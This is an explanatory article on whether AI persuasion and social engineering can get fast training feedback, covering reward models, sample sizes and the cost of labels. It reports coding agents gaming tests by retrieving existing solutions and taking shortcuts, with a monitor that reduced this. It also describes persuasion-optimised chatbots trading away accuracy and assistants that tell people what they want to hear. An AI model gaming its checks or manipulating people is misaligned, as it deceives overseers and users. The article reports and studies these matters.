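# Feedback signals for training AI persuasion and social engineering

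## What counts as fast feedback, and how AI systems learn from it

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, mostly large language models (programs that generate text), to change what people believe or do. Researchers study it in experiments where people report their opinions before and after reading a message from a language model or talking with one.

How persuasive AI systems become depends partly on the feedback that developers can train them on. A feedback signal is any measured outcome that shows how well a system did, during training or in use. For a chess program, the signal is the result of the game, while for a persuasion system it might be a click, a sale, or a changed answer on a questionnaire. Many people who work on AI expect it to improve fastest at tasks where success can be checked quickly and easily, and they often cite persuasion as a task where it can't be.

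### From a signal to a skill

A language model acquires its abilities in stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets a little better at predicting each next word in a very large body of text. This signal takes almost no extra work to obtain, because the correct next word is already in the text. Models pick up some persuasive skill this way without anyone scoring it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) points out that the text includes writing people produced to persuade others, which a model can learn to mimic.

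Everything after that is post-training, which developers use to shape the model's behaviour. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates chosen examples. The Qwen Team, a group that builds language models, writes the objective in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) as

L(θ) = −E_t [ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

where x is the prompt, y_t is the word at position t of the example answer, and π_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that word after reading everything before it. The loss L falls as the example becomes more probable. Feedback enters only through the choice of examples. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a set of three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, picked about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an early round and fine-tuned models to copy them.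 The failed conversations taught those models nothing.

Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a program can compute the score, for example by checking a sum against an answer key, nobody has to read the attempts. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described training on such automatic rewards as the major new stage of 2025, in a year-end review that Willison (2025) excerpted on his blog.

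Often no program can compute the score, so developers build a reward model. They collect outputs that already have a human judgment or a measured outcome, train a second model to predict those judgments or outcomes, and use its predictions as the score. The reward model can then score any number of new outputs with very little compute. Its score is an easily measured proxy for the quantity that matters, and the Qwen Team warns that a model in training tends to exploit the gap between the two as it grows stronger.

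Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model for persuasion by training a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much a person's belief would shift. At each turn, the persuading model produced 12 candidate replies (20 in a later study), the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. They did not use the reward model to change the persuading model's weights.

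If the candidates' true quality and their scores follow bell curves, the expected gain from taking the top-scoring one of n candidates is ρ × σ × m. Here ρ is the correlation between score and true quality, σ is the spread in quality among the candidates, and m is the average maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. Extra candidates add little, since m is about 1.63 for 12 candidates and about 1.87 for 20. There is hardly any gain when the reward model is inaccurate or the candidates are nearly identical. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that near-identical candidates may explain why selection improved commercial models less than open-source ones.

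Developers can also train a model on the outputs they select. The Qwen Team had a model write four versions of each web page, used an automated judge to pick the best, and fine-tuned the model on the winners. Its score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

### The argument from ease of checking

The best-known statement of the link between checking and progress is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a 2025 post by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei starts by observing that some answers, such as the solution to a Sudoku, are far easier to check than to find. Others are harder to check than to produce. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but showing that it benefits people would take years.

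From this Wei draws his "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

- objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is
- speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds
- scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once
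- low noise: the verdict follows the quality of the solution as tightly as possible
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are

The rate of learning explains the law. A neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of signal, so it learns less from a slow or vague check. Karpathy makes much the same argument in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), calling verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI will do well. He says a task should be efficient (the system can make many attempts), rewardable, and resettable (a new attempt can begin from the same starting point). The last condition matters a good deal for persuasion, because a person cannot be reset after an attempt.

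Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare against. Wei himself notes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) offers a more direct test, using language models to check answers. A checker helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems, which were easier to check relative to the difficulty of solving them. Models can improve themselves on Sudoku but not on factual recall, where checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as supplying it.

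A task's verifiability can also change. Wei points out that preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases in advance makes a tedious check trivial. Where no key exists, developers increasingly write rubrics, which break quality into separate criteria that a model can grade. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to the great majority of real-world tasks, where no program can confirm a correct answer.

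Skills learned on one task may also transfer to others. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how far. Narayanan thinks much learning has to happen on real tasks inside organizations, where data arrive slowly and mistakes can have serious consequences. Cotra asks whether training on games, code and simulations could transfer to domains where data are hard to collect. Narayanan accepts that strong transfer would be strong evidence against his view. If skills do transfer that well, a poor training signal for persuasion would limit AI persuasion less than the verifier's law implies.

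### Five properties of a signal

Wei's list combines some things that are better kept separate, and it omits what happens to a check after a model has trained against it. The Qwen Team covers that omission in its three tests for a signal, which are scalability, faithfulness (how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects) and robustness (whether the signal stays reliable under adversarial inputs and as the model gets stronger). Together, the two lists give five properties for judging any candidate for "fast feedback".

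| Property | The question it answers | Wei's nearest condition | The Qwen Team's nearest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | How long after an action does the score arrive? | Speed | Scalability |
| Cost per label | What does one more score cost? | Scalability | Scalability |
| Noise | How much does the score vary by chance? | Low noise | none |
| Validity | Does the score measure what matters? | Objective truth, low noise | Faithfulness |
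| Resistance to gaming | Does the score still measure it after a model has trained to raise it? | none | Robustness |

Wei's fifth condition, continuous reward, can be left out because it rarely makes a difference. As Wei notes, averaging pass-or-fail scores over many examples produces a graded score.

Noise and validity are separate problems, and buying more labels only helps with noise. Random error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, but more labels won't fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

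### A unit test, then a conversation

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks whether the output matches the expected result. It is about as good as feedback gets. Nearly all the work goes into creating the test, after which each run usually takes seconds and little computing time. There is also little noise, since the same code nearly always gets the same result on the same test. The Qwen Team builds its tests automatically from pull requests, the changes that programmers propose to shared software projects. A pipeline separates the repair from the tests that came with it and restores the software to its broken state. It keeps a test only if the test fails on the broken version and passes on the repaired one.

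Test results are not always valid. Some of the tasks that the Qwen Team examined had instructions that depended on private discussions the model could not see, and some tests treated a typo in the original software as the correct output, so good code could fail. Tests can also pass bad code. *Veritas* (2026) found that, on a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official checks more often accepted wrong solutions, while checks written by an AI agent mainly rejected correct ones.

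Gaming does still more damage, and it happens even with coding tests, which are among the most reliable feedback signals in AI. The Qwen Team logged what its coding agents did in training and found that 4.32% of attempts retrieved an existing solution instead of working one out. Those attempts passed the tests 72.34% of the time, against 59.99% overall, so the reward favoured them. On three benchmarks, an agent trained on test results alone passed using suspect shortcuts in 28.57% of attempts. When the team added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and cut the reward for shortcuts, that figure fell to 0.56%, and the share of clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

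In the persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, a paid participant in the UK first rates their agreement with three statements on a political issue, each from 0 to 100, and explains the rating in writing. The participant then talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for a set position, and afterwards rates the same statements again. The label is the difference between the ratings before and after the conversation.

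The dialogues lasted nine minutes on average, perhaps a hundred times as long as a unit test. Thousands of people can talk at once, so the delay matters less than the total time they spend. At that average length, the 56,283 conversations behind the reward model took about 8,400 hours of people's time, not counting the questionnaires. The person being persuaded also can't go back to the opinion they held at the start. While a developer can run a thousand versions of a program against one test, comparing two versions of an argument therefore takes two people, who differ in many ways.

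Someone whose rating moves from 40 to 52 may have found the chatbot convincing, or may have used the scale slightly differently the second time. Researchers therefore define the persuasive effect as the difference in average outcome between people exposed to persuasion and a control group, in percentage points (pp). A single conversation yields one noisy change score, so the effect can be measured only across many conversations.

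The scale's validity depends on what the persuader wants. It directly measures what people say they think a few minutes after the conversation, but it is a poorer guide to what they will do at an election. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that people outside a paid survey would sit through long political discussions with a chatbot.

Gaming the feedback signal is harder to define in persuasion than in code because it depends on the developer's goal. The reward model that made open-source chatbots more persuasive also lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by about 2 percentage points. For a public health agency that wants people to be both convinced and well informed, this is a loss that the signal doesn't measure. A propagandist who only wants to change opinions might not mind.

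### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion, by contrast, works through threats or incentives too strong to refuse. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is a kind of manipulation.

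They concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Jones and Bergen raise the selective use of true facts, which does not fit clearly into either category. An attitude scale registers the same ten-point shift whether evidence or a trick produced it, so a developer who trains on the shift alone will reinforce whichever works.

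Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving up access, information or money. Jones and Bergen's example of AI misuse here is phishing emails that cheat people out of money. Social engineering is mostly a form of deception, though scams that rely on threats are also partly coercive. A scam succeeds when the victim clicks, types a password or sends a payment, even if it has no lasting effect on their opinions. Each of those acts leaves a record that can serve as feedback.

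So any claim that persuasion has or lacks fast feedback has to specify an outcome. Stated beliefs are the easiest outcome to measure, and most experiments measure them, but what people do can differ from what they say they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI raised the signing rate for real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but found no evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measures the two separately, comparing AI with professional canvassers on opinions in one experiment and on real charitable donations in another.

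Lasting belief change takes the longest to observe. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. A developer who wanted to train on effects that last a month would have to wait a month for the first label, however much they spent.

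## Four views on whether persuasion has the feedback it needs

Writers on AI disagree about whether a developer could collect enough good feedback to train a highly persuasive system, and about how much that matters. Some think persuasion lacks fast feedback, so AI will improve at it more slowly than at mathematics and code. Others think the feedback is plentiful. A third group agrees that fast signals exist but says they measure clicks or momentary agreement, which are poor guides to lasting belief. A fourth thinks something other than feedback limits how persuasive AI can become. People often hold more than one of these views, and a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Beth Barnes gives arguments for the last three.

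### Persuasion will trail mathematics and code

Some people in online debates about AI use the verifier's law to argue that persuasion lags behind other AI skills. They say nobody can measure at scale how persuasive a particular reply was, so post-training has no signal to optimize, and pre-training alone doesn't supply the skill. They reject social media reach as a substitute measure. They also say AI has made no progress towards superhuman persuasion since OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, while scores on other benchmarks have risen impressively.

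A separate argument is that evolution has probably optimized human minds well for persuasion, but not for mathematics, because persuading others has affected reproductive success for a very long time. If so, superhuman persuasion is a much higher bar than superhuman algebra, and AI should reach it much later, unless AI systems begin improving themselves very quickly.

One proponent of this argument nevertheless suspects the forecast is wrong, because language models already write good oral arguments for US Supreme Court cases and persuasive comments for r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The same person thinks reinforcement learning could improve persuasion, though over a long feedback loop. Defenders of the forecast reply that courts and debate forums reward structure, legal knowledge and careful analogy, which may be quite different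 from the skills that let a cult leader gather followers.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that much learning has to happen on real tasks, which is another reason to expect delay. He and Cotra are not discussing persuasion in their conversation, but the argument applies there too. People may not want a system tested on them while it still has bugs. Narayanan thinks AI tools that write research reports are more useful than AI agents that shop because errors matter more when an agent takes costly actions in the real world.

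A chatbot that tries a clumsy argument on a paid volunteer loses almost nothing. A chatbot that negotiates for a company or campaigns for a candidate can lose the deal or the voter, so its owner will be slow to let it experiment. On this view, chatbots learn the wrong lessons in low-stakes settings and have little room to experiment in the high-stakes settings where they could learn the right ones. The argument would be weaker if simulated persuadees, language models playing the listener, reacted as real people do.

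### Feedback on persuasion is plentiful

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that engagement and persuasion suit machine learning very well because they have a short horizon (little time passes between an action and its result) and large volumes of feedback are easy to get.

She says developers can get feedback by running A/B tests, which show different versions of an advertisement or short interaction to different people, or by paying people to talk with a system and then report their opinions. She calculates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues later used to train their reward model, although her estimate covers only wages.

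Barnes also thinks the learning problem is fairly easy. A model could train on conversations lasting minutes or hours, and even if its reward depended on what the person believed several days later, this would be much simpler than learning to act in the world over days or years. The model could also imitate skilled human persuaders, and the attitude a person expresses during the conversation gives an early hint of how well the model is doing.

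Barnes therefore finds it plausible that AI could become a capable persuader several years before it can plan strategically over long periods. This is compatible with the sceptics' forecast that mathematics will come first, because persuasion could come after mathematics and code but before long-term planning.

She also compares persuasion with honest explanation. A developer can train a model to persuade by asking ordinary raters whether it persuaded them, but training a model to explain things correctly requires experts who can check the explanations. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) likewise says that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. The philosophy paper *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* draws two similar claims from computer science: that AI will far exceed human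 persuasive ability within our lifetimes, and that such systems may well not be reliably truthful.

Barnes expects that companies which train assistants on simple customer feedback will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if nobody intends it.

#### The advertising argument

Advertising seems to offer everything this view requires, and is probably the best candidate for a ready-made setting for training persuasion. Barnes estimates that digital advertising is worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year and, much more tentatively, that propaganda is worth tens of billions. Online advertisers already run experiments on real customers and record whether they click or buy.

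Yet Barnes herself writes that there are no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people. Two readers argued about that sentence in the comments under her essay. One pointed to direct response marketing, such as spam mail and online sales advertisements, which asks for an immediate action. The reader said that these marketers see the effects of A/B tests immediately and have learned from long experience that certain arguments reliably get people to buy.

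The other reader replied that the effects of advertising are tiny and that weak methods greatly exaggerate them. The first reader said this was true only of brand advertising, which promotes a name without asking for an immediate purchase. The other reader then cited a 2017 paper by Johnson and colleagues that, by that reader's account, tracked 2.2 billion Google ads through to conversions such as purchases, sign-ups and store look-ups, and still found small effects. The first reader kept citing the history of successful campaigns but named no study, despite repeated requests.

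The second reader had the better evidence, but the two were partly arguing about different things. An advertiser can still train a system on a small effect if it has enough data to detect that effect. Halving the difference between two advertisements quadruples the audience needed to detect it, so a platform that shows billions of advertisements can learn from differences that a shop with a few thousand customers could not detect.

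### The fast signals measure the wrong thing

Barnes also states the main objection to her own proposal. Asking people what they think straight after a conversation is easy, but she calls the answer "not an ideal reward signal" because it covers only the short term and what people say they believe isn't always what they believe.

She separates beliefs that strongly inform a person's actions from professed beliefs that mainly show which group the person belongs to. She suspects the second kind is easier to change and matters less. If so, a system rewarded for any change in professed belief would tend to drift towards targeting the opinions that are easiest to change, and its score would rise with little effect on the world.

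Long time horizons cause a separate problem. Barnes sketches an optimistic scenario for ten years ahead in which authoritarian states never get much out of persuasive technology, because data on long-term opinion change are hard to collect and nobody has a strong incentive to perform well over several years.

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor also consider how much a listener gives up by agreeing. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, as quoted in the rebuttal *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), discusses a set of persuasion tests on leading language models. Some tests asked participants at the end whether they believed a claim. Others asked them to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which the essay points out people often do voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such tests do not necessarily show whether AI could talk people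 into doing something dangerous.

Barnes offers two replies to the worry about lasting belief. First, developers can run follow-up surveys or track how people's use of a product changes over the longer term, and both will become easier once people talk regularly with AI characters. Second, lasting belief may be unnecessary, because it may be enough for a system to persuade someone to trust it above other sources and to come back before the effect wears off. If she is right, return visits, an engagement metric companies already collect, would track the persuader's goal much more closely than it first appears.

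### Something other than the signal sets the limit

#### People are hard to move

The evolutionary argument also applies to listeners. Barnes reasons that our ancestors faced selection both for manipulating others and for avoiding manipulation. We should therefore expect few easy ways to change what people do in important matters through short interactions with someone they have no reason to trust.

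The evidence she collected in 2021 mostly fits. Political canvassing in the United States appeared to have small effects, if any. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Studies of propaganda and misinformation found some measurable effects, such as a shift of one or two percentage points in vote share, although the people studied had often seen only minutes of television a week. She also mentions MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research programme on mind control, which had little success, though her impression is that the CIA did not run it very carefully.

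Others make the point more generally by comparing the skill ceilings of different activities, or how much room each leaves for skill. The ceiling is very low in tic-tac-toe, moderately high in medicine and law, and very high in chess and mathematics, where a few people dominate everyone else. They argue that high ceilings tend to occur in formal systems with clear rules, objective measures of success and little noise. Persuasion involves people who change their minds for unrelated reasons and resist when they notice someone trying to persuade them. Beyond a fairly low level of skill, they argue, success in sales depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

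Narayanan and Kapoor base a forecast on a similar idea. They think that in many areas a large share of the error comes from randomness in the world and that human performance is already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans in two of these areas, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The view that persuasion has a low ceiling and the view that it lacks feedback both predict slow progress. A better way of measuring changed minds would lead to rapid gains if the obstacle is a lack of feedback, but even perfect measurement would bring little improvement if the ceiling is low.

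*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers with the history of chess. David Levy, an international master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. This history is a warning against confident forecasts, but chess has the clear rules and low noise that persuasion lacks, according to the ceiling argument.

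The rebuttal's direct evidence is a controlled study and several suicides that people have linked to chatbots. In the study, GPT-4 was given personal information about its opponents and beat humans in most one-on-one debates, but the debates did not ask anyone to act against their interests. The deaths are the gravest kind of harm, but they don't show how chatbots compare with trained human persuaders. Stronger evidence has since appeared. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, summarizes a finding that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans on policy opinions and charitable giving across 18,978 conversations. But a donation is the kind of small, often voluntary cost that Narayanan and Kapoor had already set aside.

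Another reply is that every effective salesperson, politician or cult leader fails with most people, but most people may be susceptible to somebody. A system that could adopt whichever manner suited each listener would then exceed any single human persuader, even if it used only techniques that humans have already used. The length of contact also matters. Barnes thinks that personal attention is the scarce resource in persuasion today, and that partners and friends probably influence people far more than campaigns do. Weak results from a few minutes with a stranger are therefore little evidence about the effect of months with a companion.

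#### General ability and trust are enough

The opposite view is that persuasive power will come as a by-product of other skills. Barnes's example is an AI assistant that gives someone correct and relevant information about daily life, which they can check for themselves. Over time the person comes to trust it on questions they can't check, asks it before asking friends, and lets it summarize the news.

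In this story the assistant is trained to be useful, which is much easier to verify than persuasion, and it gains influence through its record of good answers. It might never need to argue for anything, because choosing what the person reads could be enough. Some critics object that this is deference to a competent adviser and that calling it persuasion confuses the issue. The label matters less than how the effect is measured, because an experiment that records attitudes before and after one conversation would miss most of it.

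For each of three kinds of system, Barnes estimated the probability that it becomes technically possible, with roughly $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI can do long-term strategic planning.

| System | What it would achieve, about half the time | Barnes's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | A forewarned stranger talks with it and, for the next few days, trusts it above other sources | 15% |
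| Companion | After some months, the person has an emotional bond with it, and it sways their opinions as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | The person prefers its advice to that of friends on questions they can't check, and lets it filter their information | 30% |

She called the numbers "very made-up" and expected them to change a lot. In her estimates, the two systems that work through long contact are still twice as likely as the one that must persuade a stranger.

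General ability might also reduce how much practice an AI needs to learn persuasion. In an exchange with Narayanan, Cotra worries that AI companies are heading straight for a system that can learn new tasks from very few examples. Such a system would need far fewer live conversations than Barnes's 30 million chats.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Most of these differences turn on things that researchers can measure:

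- How much does one usable measurement of a changed mind cost, and how much of it is noise? Thirty million chats are worth far less if each says little about which reply worked.
- When developers have trained or selected models on measured attitude change, how much more persuasive did the models become?
- Do a person's replies during a conversation show how well the persuasion is going, early enough to be useful?
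- Can records from debate forums, or simulated persuadees, stand in for live participants?
- How large are the effects of advertising, and can advertisers detect the difference between two versions well enough to train on it?
- Do clicks on phishing messages and payments to scammers form a reliable signal, or do they mostly reflect who received the message?
- When engagement rises, do stated attitudes and real actions move with it?
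- How fast does persuasion fade, and can a system learn from a reward that arrives weeks late?
- How far do law and research ethics limit experiments on people, especially people who haven't agreed to take part?
- Have models become more persuasive without any persuasion signal, simply by becoming more capable?
- How close are skilled human persuaders to the most that anyone could achieve, particularly when agreeing would cost the listener something?

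## The cost and noise of measuring changed minds

How much a developer could learn from Barnes's thirty million paid chats depends on how informative each chat is. Researchers can measure a persuasive chatbot's average effect quite cheaply, but it is much harder to tell whether a particular reply changed someone's mind.

### How experiments isolate an effect

Most studies of AI persuasion use the before-and-after ratings described earlier and randomly assign participants to a persuasive conversation or a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* both average participants' ratings of three statements per issue, so one careless answer affects the result less.

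Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the persuasion, including traits nobody measured. A control group is needed because ratings can change without any persuasion. Someone may think harder about an issue after writing a few sentences on it, and a person whose first answer was extreme often gives a milder one the next time. Subtracting the control group's average removes these changes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the control group had no persuasive conversation. In the later ones, it chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, which also removes any effect of spending time with a chatbot.

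Researchers then compare the second ratings, adjusting for the first. People's initial ratings differ widely, and most of those differences remain after the conversation, so they would otherwise obscure the persuader's effect. If the first and second ratings correlate at r, the adjustment multiplies the spread of the ratings by √(1 − r²). For example, with a spread of 30 points and a correlation of 0.8, the adjusted spread is 18 points, and the experiment needs only 36% as many people as it would without the adjustment.

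The first rating also shows how much room a person has to move toward the chatbot's position. Across the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the average effect was 9.4 percentage points overall but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. A developer who trained a chatbot on opinion shifts without adjusting for the first rating would reward it partly for happening to talk to people who disagreed.

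### How many people it takes

Let σ be the standard deviation of the adjusted ratings within a group, and δ the true difference between two groups. With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Researchers usually aim for 80% statistical power, which means that if the difference is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. For that, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for n gives

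n per group ≈ 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

A σ of 20 points is a reasonable working assumption, though Hackenburg and colleagues' results imply a slightly smaller one. Their best prompting strategy beat the plain instruction to be persuasive by 2.29 pp (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75). If their eight strategies split the roughly 91,000 conversations equally, that interval corresponds to a σ of about 17.5. The same calculation on their personalization result, again assuming an even split, gives about 16.

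| True difference | An effect of about this size | People per group if σ = 20 | People per group if σ = 17.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pp | A conversation with a leading model, against no persuasion | 63 | 48 |
| 2.32 pp | Adding a reward model to open-source chatbots | 1,170 | 890 |
| 0.43 pp | Personalizing the conversation | 34,000 | 26,000 |

A little over a hundred people are enough to show that a good chatbot persuades, but finding out which of two good chatbots persuades better can take thousands. Training depends on the second kind of comparison, which takes more people as a system improves because the remaining differences shrink.

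The formula also helps in interpreting results that look like failures. *AI out-persuades expert humans* aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders, a target set by its budget and the number of available participants. With that many conversations and σ at 20, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 2.5 pp or more. After elite debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them, their effect rose by 1.0 pp, which was not statistically significant (interval −0.5 to +2.5 pp). The coaching may have done anything from nothing to making the debaters more than a quarter more persuasive.

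### One conversation as a label

Those sample sizes are for comparing averages. Training a model requires a label for each conversation, and those labels are much noisier.

Suppose that the true persuasiveness of conversations has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that differences between listeners add a standard deviation of 20. The variances are 4 and 400, so the conversation accounts for 4/404, or about 1%, of the variation in the labels. The rest comes from the listener, including how much they care about the issue, how they use the scale, and whether they are tired. If the developer tries two styles of argument once each, on different people, the better style gets the higher label only about 53% of the time. The developer would have to average about 100 conversations per style before style accounted for half of the variation in the scores.

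The true difference may be smaller than two points. *AI out-persuades expert humans* estimated that the true effectiveness of human persuaders of the same class has a standard deviation of about 0.7 pp. At that spread, the persuader's skill accounts for about 0.1% of the variance in single-conversation labels. Chatbots can differ more than that when developers give them different instructions (the best prompt added 2.29 pp), but two candidate replies from the same model to the same message probably differ less. Each label also covers a whole conversation, which averaged seven turns in Hackenburg and colleagues' data, so its value can't be traced to a particular reply.

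Human persuaders get equally poor feedback. The coaching tool showed each debater how far their earlier conversations (about 18 per debater) had moved the other person. An average of 18 shifts has a chance error of nearly 5 points, far larger than the real differences between debaters. This may be one reason the coaching achieved so little.

### What a label costs

The persuadees in *AI out-persuades expert humans* earned about £12 an hour. At that rate, a nine-minute conversation, the average length in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, costs £1.80 in wages. The later conversations had a median length of 14 minutes, which comes to £2.80 each. At £1.80 each, wages for the 56,283 conversations behind the reward model would be about £100,000. These figures leave out the time people spend on questionnaires, the recruitment site's commission, computing and staff.

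For comparison, suppose a unit test uses one processor core for ten seconds and the core costs 5p an hour to rent, both round-number assumptions. One run then costs about 0.014p, so a single attitude label costs as much as 13,000 test runs. This understates the gap because the attitude label is much noisier. Averaging a hundred conversations costs £180, the price of more than a million test runs, and half the variation in that score is still noise.

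These ratios explain why nobody would choose persuasion over code for practising reinforcement learning, but they don't put the labels out of reach. A developer with £10 million for wages could buy about 5.5 million conversations, roughly a hundred times as many as the reward model used. Sceptics are right that persuasion can't be measured from a single reply, but it can be measured across large collections of conversations, and enough of them can provide much of the information that individual labels lack.

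### Getting more from each label

The simplest saving is to use the same people more than once, which reduces recruitment and screening. The 76,977 participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' three experiments were 42,357 different people, many of whom took part more than once. The persuadees in *AI out-persuades expert humans* averaged nearly three conversations each, and within a study each session covered a different issue. Repeat participation also lets researchers compare two persuaders on the same person, which cancels out that person's general readiness to agree. If stable habits like this accounted for a quarter of the remaining spread, the experiment would need a quarter fewer conversations. People who have done the task several times may answer differently from newcomers, but the AI's advantage also held among people in their first session.

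Pooling data across conversations is a second way to reduce the number of people needed. A reward model can be trained on tens of thousands of conversations without establishing whether any one of them worked, because the training picks up features that recur across many of them. The number of fact-checkable claims is the clearest example. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.30 percentage points. Testing the effect of one extra claim directly would take about 70,000 people per group. Their estimate was still fairly precise, with a range of 0.23 to 0.38 points, because their eight prompting strategies produced very different numbers of claims and every conversation contributed to the same slope.

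Developers can also divide their conversations unevenly among versions of a chatbot. With sixteen versions and 16,000 conversations, an equal split gives each version 1,000. If the developer instead runs four rounds of 4,000 conversations and drops the weaker half of the versions after each round, the last two versions get 3,750 conversations each, and the chance error in their averages falls by almost half. However, the first round has only 250 conversations per version, so it may eliminate the best one by chance.

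*AI out-persuades expert humans* used a tournament of this kind to find talented amateurs. Its 1,154 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) held 9,475 conversations over four rounds, and the best performers in each round advanced. The top performers later achieved an effect of 7.2 pp, against 4.7 pp for randomly chosen crowd workers, but they also had more practice and higher pay. If true skill typically varies by only 0.7 pp among crowd workers, picking the top tenth without error would add about 1.2 pp, so practice, pay or luck probably produced part of the 2.5 pp gap.

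### What political campaigns have learned from testing

Political campaigns were paying to measure persuasion before chatbots could hold a conversation. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that US campaigns ran on Swayable, a commercial testing platform, during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements on over 500,000 respondents. The archive includes every test that met the researchers' criteria, whatever the result, which avoids the usual bias towards publishing successes.

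Viewers watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, about smoking for instance, and then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average advertisement moved them by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The measured effects varied a lot from one advertisement to the next, but much of that was chance. After removing the chance variation, Hewitt and colleagues put the true standard deviation between advertisements at 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively. (The article's text gives 1.5 for the first of these, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.)

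By the power formula, these tests were far too small. The presidential ones had about 717 people per advertisement, whereas detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take around 70,000 if ratings vary by 20 points here too. Testing was still useful because a campaign has to broadcast something. It only has to choose the advertisement with the best score, and it loses little if the runner-up was just as good. For a test of four advertisements, about the average for the archive, the selection formula from the first section gives the top scorer an expected effect roughly 50% larger than the average advertisement's in 2018, and around 15% larger in the 2020 presidential race.

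Hewitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with simulations of a US Senate campaign. Based on practitioners' figures, they assume that each test subject costs $2.50 and each advertisement costs $15,000 to produce. Under these assumptions, a campaign that wants the most votes should spend about 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing alternative advertisements.

Training a model is closer to the campaign's problem than to the scientist's, because the algorithm only has to pick the better reply somewhat more often than the worse one, over a great many choices. It doesn't need proof that any one reply is better, so weak labels can be enough if there are many of them.

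The archive gives less reason to expect its lessons to last. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features that academics and consultants consider important, such as an advertisement's tone, its messenger or the emotion it aims for, predicted its effect. Only one of their 39 comparisons across elections showed a feature having a statistically significant effect in the same direction each time. That feature was how "pushy" the advertisement was, and it predicted how much people liked a candidate but not how they would vote. Features that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. If persuasive chatbots have the same problem, a developer would have to keep buying new labels as the news and public opinion change.

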